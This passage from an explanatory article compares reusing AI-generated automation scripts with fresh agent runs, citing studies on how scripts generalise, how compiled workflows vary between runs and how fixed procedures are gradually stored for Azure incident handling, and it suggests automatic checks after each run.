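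*ActionEngine* (2026) runs a generated program one small block at a time. If a block fails, a model examines the screen and edits the code or the plan until the task can continue. These repairs make the task more likely to succeed, but they leave the user with a different script from the one that worked before.

A script can also fail on new data because the model hard-coded details specific to one occasion. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows from a single recorded run, the alarm workflow succeeded on 4 of 10 new instances and the song workflow on 2 of 10. With three recorded runs, both succeeded on all ten. A single run includes only one alarm, moved in one direction, with no sign that either can vary. They cite a similar finding for FlashScript, a system whose programs handled new cases much better when the model wrote them from a general form of the request instead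 of from one run alone.

#### A new script for the same request

If the user discards the script and asks again, the model's output can vary again for all the same reasons. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled each of their three workflows three times from the same recorded runs. The three versions of the artist workflow had 20, 15 and 19 steps, but all nine compiled workflows solved all ten of their test instances.

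These tasks had clear instructions and automatic tests. Even so, before the researchers set a standard input format, compiling the same runs three times produced three workflows that each required different inputs. Each would have worked with a program that supplied its inputs, but the workflows were not interchangeable.

If the request is ambiguous, the outcome can also change between runs. If a user asks for the log files to be deleted and the agent uses the shell loop this month and the `find` command next month, the second run deletes `.system.log`, which the first left in place. Saving and reusing the first script avoids this.

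### When a fresh run does better

A task sometimes needs different steps when it is repeated. An agent that starts fresh can read the folder, notice that the server has begun to use new file names, and delete the right files. In the Venmo task, an agent could have looked for the missing recipient in the phone's contacts, as one had done in the recorded run.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that uses both fresh agent runs and stored procedures to handle faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. Once a procedure has succeeded at least ten times, with at least 90% of runs taking the same sequence of actions, the system converts it into fixed steps that use a model only to interpret information. After at least 50 more successes and a human review, the system can remove the model entirely.

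One of these fully fixed procedures broke when an update to network equipment changed the layout of a command's output. The system went back to the version with a model, which could read the new layout, and removed the model again after a series of successful runs. After eight months, about 45% of runs used no model, 30% used one for interpretation, and in 25% an agent carried out the investigation. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%, although Malik had no comparison group and other changes may have contributed.

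The change of layout was easy to catch because the procedure failed outright. But a script with a mistake in its rule may run without errors and repeat the same damage, such as deleting `.system.log` every night until somebody changes the script. A fresh agent run might avoid the mistake by chance, as the second Django run did.

A fresh run might also repeat the same mistake. Salva and Taguelmimt had open models carry out written tests of websites in batches of 20 runs. They found that a high consistency score for Qwen3-14B didn't imply correct behaviour, because the model could also fail predictably. The result therefore still needs to be checked when an agent repeats a task with fresh runs.

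A mistake that happens on every run is easier to trace than one that happens only on some runs, but a scheduled script can repeat the mistake many times before anyone looks. The user can limit this by having ordinary software check the outcome after each run. For the log folder, it could confirm that `notes.txt` and `.system.log` still exist and that the folder has shrunk. If either check fails, the software can suspend the schedule and pass the job to an agent or a person.
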